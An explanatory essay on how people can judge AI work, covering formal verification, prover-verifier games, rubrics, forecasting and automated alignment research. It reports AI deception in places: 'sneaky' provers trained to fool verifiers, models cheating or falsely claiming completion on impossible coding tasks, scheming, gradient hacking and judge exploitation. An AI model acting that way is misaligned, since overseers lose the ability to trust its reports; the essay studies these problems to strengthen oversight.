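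Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source code libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

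The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

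The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers what the 239 test programs do, which may not include everything in the libraries.
- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory.
- It relies on a formal model of the chip and of Linux, which could be wrong.
- Claude patched some of the code first, so in those cases the proof covers the patched version.

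It also doesn't show that the libraries do their jobs, because a program that ignored its input and exited immediately would meet the same specification. The seL4 proof establishes *functional correctness*, meaning that the code does what a detailed specification describes, so comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the speed-up. Proofcraft (2026) extended the seL4 proofs in August 2026 by proving that, on another type of chip, seL4 stops applications from learning information without authorisation, though this too depends on a list of assumptions.

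AI has also saved a lot of work in proving stronger properties. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the Anthropic project, says that Claude proved that compression code in Linux follows its published standard. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of 1,276 statements from one formal language to another, with proofs that it was correct. The work took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

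Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, which a proof that a program never crashes can miss. These bugs break the unstated rules for how software should behave and rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a login page that accepts any password could run for years without crashing.

### Whether the specification is right

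Wentworth, who doubts that judging is generally easy, raised this problem in 2022 with the example of hiring a contractor to write part of an app. In principle, formal verification could show that the contractor's code does what the customer wants and has no security holes. But Wentworth argued that even if the customer knew exactly what they wanted, stating it in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. Wentworth also expected a security expert to distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

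Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. He and Wentworth could both be right, because Wentworth is comparing the specification with the code. A specification as long as seL4's code would still be far shorter than seL4's proof. If AI writes both the code and the proof, oversight depends mainly on whether people can judge the specification more easily than the code. They can for a no-crash property, which is almost the same for every program, but it's less clear that they can for a specification of what one customer wants.

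*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much reading a proof can save. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the chip works. At 100 lines an hour, a person could read the 26,000 lines in 260 hours, while the whole proof would take over 30 working years. But 26,000 lines is still a lot of difficult material, and an AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, so reviewers can't assume that they express what people meant.

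Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Researchers had used one collection of expert-written specifications as an answer key. One analysis found that 10% of them were wrong, and Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) later found errors or ambiguities in another 18%, as they report in *VeriEquivBench*.

A specification can also be true of the code but too weak to rule out incorrect programs. Suppose a program should find a number in a sorted list and return its position, or −1 if the number isn't there. A specification might require only that the result is at least −1 and less than the length of the list. Correct code meets this requirement, but so does a program that always returns −1.

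Zeng and colleagues test for this by checking the match in both directions. The code has to meet the specification, and the specification has to rule out every result except the one the code gives. For example, suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, but its specification requires only that the result be at least *a*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the code returns 5, but the specification would also allow 3 or 100, so the pair fails the test.

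This catches loose specifications but not misunderstandings that the code and the specification share. If someone wanted the smaller number, the code and the specification could both be for the larger one and still match. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a model translate the specification back into ordinary language, so that the user can see whether it describes what they wanted. The test can also fail a good specification that deliberately allows more than one right answer. For example, if the number appears twice in the list, either position might be acceptable, but the code returns only one.

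Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises Nadim Kobeissi's review of partly verified cryptographic libraries, which found 13 issues. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, and four were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) says the two most severe flaws were in a library that Signal's code depends on, but it is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the libraries' developer. A user who hears that a library is "verified" may not know which parts the proofs cover.

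One way to reduce mistakes in a specification is to copy a document people already trust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a specification that follows a US government standard so closely that cryptographers can compare the two line by line. The specification also runs as a program, so people can test it on inputs with known results. Most tasks people want AI to do have no such standard to copy.

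### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Much useful work can't come with a formal proof, but a model can learn to explain its work in a way that people find easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for right answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually made little sense. People who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

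They then set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover has two roles. In its helpful role, it tries to write right solutions that the verifier will accept. In its sneaky role, it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
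2. The prover trains against this verifier, with a random role for each problem. A solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average loses 1 point. One that scores 0.8 above average gains 0.8 if it suits the prover's role and loses 0.8 if it doesn't.

Both models start afresh in each round, so only the verifier's examples change. The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions which tricks to look for, and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that a small verifier trained to catch those tricks can follow.

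Over several rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. In its helpful role, it became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably, even though the training used no human judgements. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often right. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by working out the answer separately from the solution it writes for the judge.

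People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single wrong step, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. The pilot study behind this result had design flaws, but it suggests that the training also makes the model better at deceiving people. That could be useful for training critics, but dangerous if a deployed model took on the sneaky role.

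The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, possibly because the verifier couldn't do its job at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

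Training both models in the game also requires correct answers, so on tasks without them, developers would have to hope that the habit of writing clearly carries over. Asking for a clearer format doesn't replace this training. In the 2026 DeepMind experiments on debate, requiring short numbered steps made a model exploit its judge sooner.

### Turning a vague goal into a list of criteria

A *rubric* replaces a question such as "Is this good medical advice?" with a list of narrower ones. This is a form of decomposition in which someone chooses the parts before seeing the answer. A person or model then marks each item, and the reward can be

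(total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items).

Suppose a system advises people with frequent headaches. The rubric gives 5 points for naming symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for asking about medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last items gets 7 of 10 points, or 0.7, and the developer can see that it didn't ask about medicines.

But taking painkillers too often can itself cause headaches, and the rubric doesn't list this, so an answer earns nothing for warning about it. If answers have a length limit, training will tend to replace the warning with something that scores points. A doctor reading the whole answer might notice the omission, but a judge who marks only the listed items won't.

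The reward for DeepSeek's proof grader had a similar gap, because at first it didn't check whether the reported flaws were real. The researchers knew what was missing, so they could add that check.

Developers can look for items missing from a rubric by asking experts to rank whole answers and comparing their rankings with the rubric's. If an expert prefers an answer that scored lower, the expert's reason may belong in the rubric. This only works where experts can judge whole answers, but they don't have to judge every one.

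Agents that write their own criteria, like those in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, can also overlook a requirement, even if they set the criteria in advance.

Making a rubric item easier to mark can also make it a worse measure of what people wanted. A judge can quickly check whether a report cites three studies, but it takes much longer to find out whether those studies support the report's conclusion. If the rubric covers only the number of studies, a model can earn the points with irrelevant citations.

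### Asking for predictions

A research system could make claims that nobody can evaluate by reading its arguments. One option is to have the system assign a probability to each possible result of an experiment before anyone runs it. The judge then only has to compare the predictions with the results, and the system can't change its explanation afterwards to fit them.

The score should reward honest probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalises a prediction by the square of its error. If the system gives a result a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.01 if the result happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the system thinks the real chance is *q* but reports *p*, it expects a penalty of

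*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the system does best by reporting its actual estimate. It could still score well by making only easy predictions, so developers should compare it with a simple forecaster on the same questions.

A correct prediction supports a claim only if other explanations made that result less likely. Suppose a system claims that a new training method has stopped a model from deceiving people, but the model may instead have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. If a clean test result has a 90% chance under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second, a judge who starts at even odds should be only 53% confident in the first explanation after seeing one. Ten independent clean results would raise that confidence to about 76%. A single clean result from a harder test, with a 90% chance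 under the first explanation but only 10% under the second, would take the judge from even odds to 90%.

The judge therefore doesn't have to follow the system's argument, but choosing good experiments requires thinking of other explanations, which critics can suggest. People also have to keep the system from influencing the result, since a system that runs its own experiment can make a prediction come true. And some claims take too long to test. It would take years to learn whether Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet is healthy, and no experiment on today's models can directly confirm how a much more capable one will behave.

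### When the exchange is worth making

Formal proofs, rubrics and predictions often replace the problem of judging an output with the problem of judging whether a specification, a list of criteria or an experiment captures what people wanted. This helps if the specification, list or experiment is shorter or clearer than the output, or can be reused. For example, if a specification takes 40 hours to write and check, and reviewing one program takes 5 hours, reusing the specification saves time after eight programs.

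Reusing a specification also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 programs are reviewed separately, and each review has an independent 10% chance of passing a serious flaw. About ten flawed programs would get through, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 30,000. If all 100 are instead checked against one specification, which has a 10% chance of containing a loophole that affects every program, there is a 90% chance that no program has the flaw and a 10% chance that all of them could. The shared specification is much safer if even one flawed program would be a disaster, whereas separate reviews are safer if people can cope with ten flawed programs but not a hundred.

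Developers can reduce the risk of a shared loophole by testing the specification on deliberately bad outputs, such as the program that always returns −1, and by having people review a sample of the outputs that pass. These precautions matter most if a model trains against the specification, because training rewards the model for exploiting any loophole it finds.

Replacing direct judgment of the work with a test against a specification is a poor trade if people don't know what they want well enough to recognise a bad specification. A program that passes a precise but mistaken test may look safe, whereas a judge of the original work might at least admit to being unsure.

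## For which frontier tasks may judging be as hard as doing?

People would like advanced AI to do some work that nobody knows how to test well, such as planning decades ahead or establishing that a new AI system is safe. A judge has to rely mostly on their own opinion of this work, and may need nearly as much knowledge as it took to produce. Why the work is hard to judge and what might help both differ from task to task.

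### Why some work is hard to judge

Some tasks, such as choosing a research direction, have no agreed criteria. Two experts can agree on every fact about two proposals and still prefer different ones, because one cares more about how important the problem is and the other about the chance of solving it. More information about the proposals won't settle their disagreement.

Evidence about long-term forecasts and strategies arrives late. Suppose one AI system puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. A judge who at first finds both equally credible, and then sees 20 years without a nuclear war, should be only 60% confident in the lower figure. Other plans are too dangerous to try. Developers could learn a lot about a system's intentions by giving it control of a country's weapons, but they couldn't do so safely.

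A safety audit may conclude that a model has no hidden aim. Clean tests can't fully prove that conclusion, although one clear example of a hidden aim would disprove it, as with security holes.

An argument can also depend on concepts the judge doesn't have. An AI system might learn categories by comparing thousands of models, then use them to explain another model's behaviour, even though they don't match any human idea. It could simplify the explanation, but the judge would then be assessing only the simplified version.

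Other conclusions rest on a large body of related evidence. An overall safety assessment, for example, might cite hundreds of studies. A judge could evaluate each study correctly and still get the conclusion wrong by not noticing how many depend on the same assumption.

Deciding whether a new AI system is safe can involve all of these problems at once, and developers hope to automate much of the research behind such decisions.

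### Three kinds of research

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about whether people can safely automate alignment research. He distinguished three kinds of research by how people can evaluate it.

Work with a measurable target, such as making a model train faster, is the easiest to judge because anyone with the equipment can repeat the training and time it. Ordinary empirical science, such as biology, is harder to judge because someone has to interpret the experiments. But a wrong interpretation tends to produce failed predictions, and Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of judging this kind of work. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people mostly have to judge whether the argument seems right. Carlsmith thinks their record is worse here, for example in philosophy and in predictions about the distant future.

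Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how people can check it, not on how much abstract thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that this matters for whole fields. In science, a few people with good judgement may recognise the right theory from indirect hints, as with plate tectonics, and then collect direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. Conceptual research lacks this second stage, so bad ideas can survive, and the people who hold them can hire others who agree with them.

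Another commenter objected that empirical science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. The commenter thought the figures differed because one experiment hadn't measured what its authors believed it had, since a chemical can leave the gap between two cells before either cell reabsorbs it.

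Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that experiments can test the idea once someone suggests it. The commenter answered that people can usually check a missing idea that an AI system identifies, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith compared this to asking AI for a better model design, where people also never learn which ideas it failed to suggest. But missing an objection to a safety argument could lead developers to release a dangerous system, whereas missing a better design slows progress.

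Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances that no experiment could test.

### Why reviewers may miss an AI researcher's mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues are more worried. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps research whether the next is safe. This research mainly produces an estimate of the chance that the next generation is *scheming*, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the estimate could look convincing and be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

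Fuzzy tasks contrast with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. It's hard to write an exact rule for what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can tell whether there is one in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because a model trained on that judgement learns the same flaws.

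Tasks that look well defined can include many judgement calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret what the model did. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes in decisions like these. But if the mistake is to judge a dangerous system safe, people may discover it only after releasing the system.

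Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than a human researcher's. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Others will be mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could reveal a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

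Agents could also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and copies of one model are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Eventually, people may be unable to follow some of the agents' arguments.

Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can now catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as tasks get harder to check.

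The 2024 experiment described earlier supports the argument about approval, because training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. The other reasons are mostly predictions. Developers can also demand more from agents than most human researchers would tolerate. In a study by Chen and colleagues, agents had to write a short paper describing each method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code did anything materially different from the description.

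### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose ten studies all find that a new system isn't scheming. Each study has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that would lead to this finding for any system. Without such a mistake, the study would detect a scheming system. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming should lower that to about 9% after the first study.

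If the studies' mistakes are independent, ten clean results leave about a 1 in 10 billion chance that the system is scheming. But all ten studies might depend on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false. If they do, they are all sound or all unsound together, so the last nine add nothing to the first. The table gives the chance that the system is scheming.

| Studies that find no scheming | Independent mistakes | One shared assumption | Partly shared mistakes |
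|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 9.1% | 2.0% |

In the last column, each study still has a 10% chance of being mistaken, but only 2 of those 10 percentage points come from an assumption the studies share. With ten studies, nearly all the risk that every study is mistaken comes from that assumption. An assessor who treated the studies as independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 200 million.

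A shared assumption can also help. Suppose each study covers a different danger, and the safety assessment needs all ten to be sound. The assessment has a 90% chance of being correct if the studies share the assumption, but only a 35% chance if their mistakes are independent. The assessor therefore has to know both how the studies support the conclusion and how their mistakes are related.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can be related because the same AI model wrote them, the same reviewers approved them, or they use the same methods and concepts. Comparing studies two at a time won't always reveal the connection. Suppose three studies each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong ones is always odd. Any two of them will look unrelated, but all three will be wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

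The connections can also change suddenly. A new model might learn *gradient hacking*, behaving during training in ways that influence how training changes it. Every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling mostly treat combining the parts as straightforward. In the original form of debate, for example, a claim follows logically from its sub-claims, so the judge only needs to check whether a disputed sub-claim is false. In a safety assessment, the answer to each sub-question is a probability, and the result also depends on how correlated the errors are. Every study in all three columns of the table has a 90% chance of being sound. A judge could confirm this for all ten studies and still not know whether the risk is 9% or 1 in 10 billion.

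Newer debate protocols can assign probabilities to sub-claims or combine sub-claims using an agreed rule, but perhaps nobody knows the right rule for studies that share hidden assumptions.

Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few studies that matter most, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. The agent would score well if a second agent could use the new studies to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have much less to read. But if the original studies all made the same mistake, the new ones could score well by repeating it.

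### Whether models can judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs.

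When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

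The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. None of the others did distinguishably better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would be a roughly 40–50% chance of the best scoring about 60% or higher. But Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

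Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is much worse than guessing. On same-question pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, although they had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

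Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These scores measure agreement with researchers, who could be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models wrote little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and resources.

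More time would resolve only some of the disagreements between researchers. According to an analysis of their discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might eventually settle these. But 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, and no experiment can show which weights are right.

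### Research with a score to aim at

AI agents doing research have done much better on problems with a measurable target. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures in small models, including deception, making up facts and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score.

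On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. They combined the results from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however much it improved the model's scores on the others.

For comparison, 28 people who had published research on these failures spent up to eight hours developing their own methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because the people couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. But giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, which suggests they didn't need human guidance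 for this kind of problem.

The agents' methods also reduced failures on benchmarks they hadn't trained against. However, the study shows how easily researchers can miss a harmful side effect. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely if the training had no effect on this ability.

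Other recent tests also find that AI does well once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results, while another AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, although the estimate is very uncertain (1.15 to 4.37 times).

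Choosing the problem seems to be harder. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 proposals, which models wrote from the research available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much further off on specific approaches. Like agreement with experts, this comparison measures how closely models match human choices, and people may not have chosen the best approaches either.

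### Whether automated research can improve judging

Carlsmith hopes that developers can automate empirical research first, then use it to make conceptual research easier to evaluate. For example, agents could search for ways to train better critics or for better tools to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues' results make this plausible wherever researchers can measure success. In another of their experiments, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

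Researchers can also create scores for some fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a project that finished after the agents' training data ends. The agents would continue the project, and researchers could compare the agents' decisions with the project's eventual findings. They also suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of related events, since that requires the same skill as combining related studies.

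This could help with several problems that make work hard to judge. With better detectors, finding no hidden aim would be stronger evidence that none exists, and better explanations could make some unfamiliar concepts easier to understand. But no tool can make the results of a 20-year plan arrive sooner or determine how much experts should value novelty.

A bigger difficulty is that agents can only improve what the score measures. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results very well without learning anything about honesty, and no one could tell from its high score.

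Automated research might also speed up the development of more capable AI more than it speeds up safety work. Chen and colleagues point out that harder alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in their study. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay wrote that developers can recover from failed attempts to make AI more capable, but may not be able to recover from wrongly judging a system to be safe. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He thinks restraint in developing more capable AI is important even if people manage to automate alignment research.
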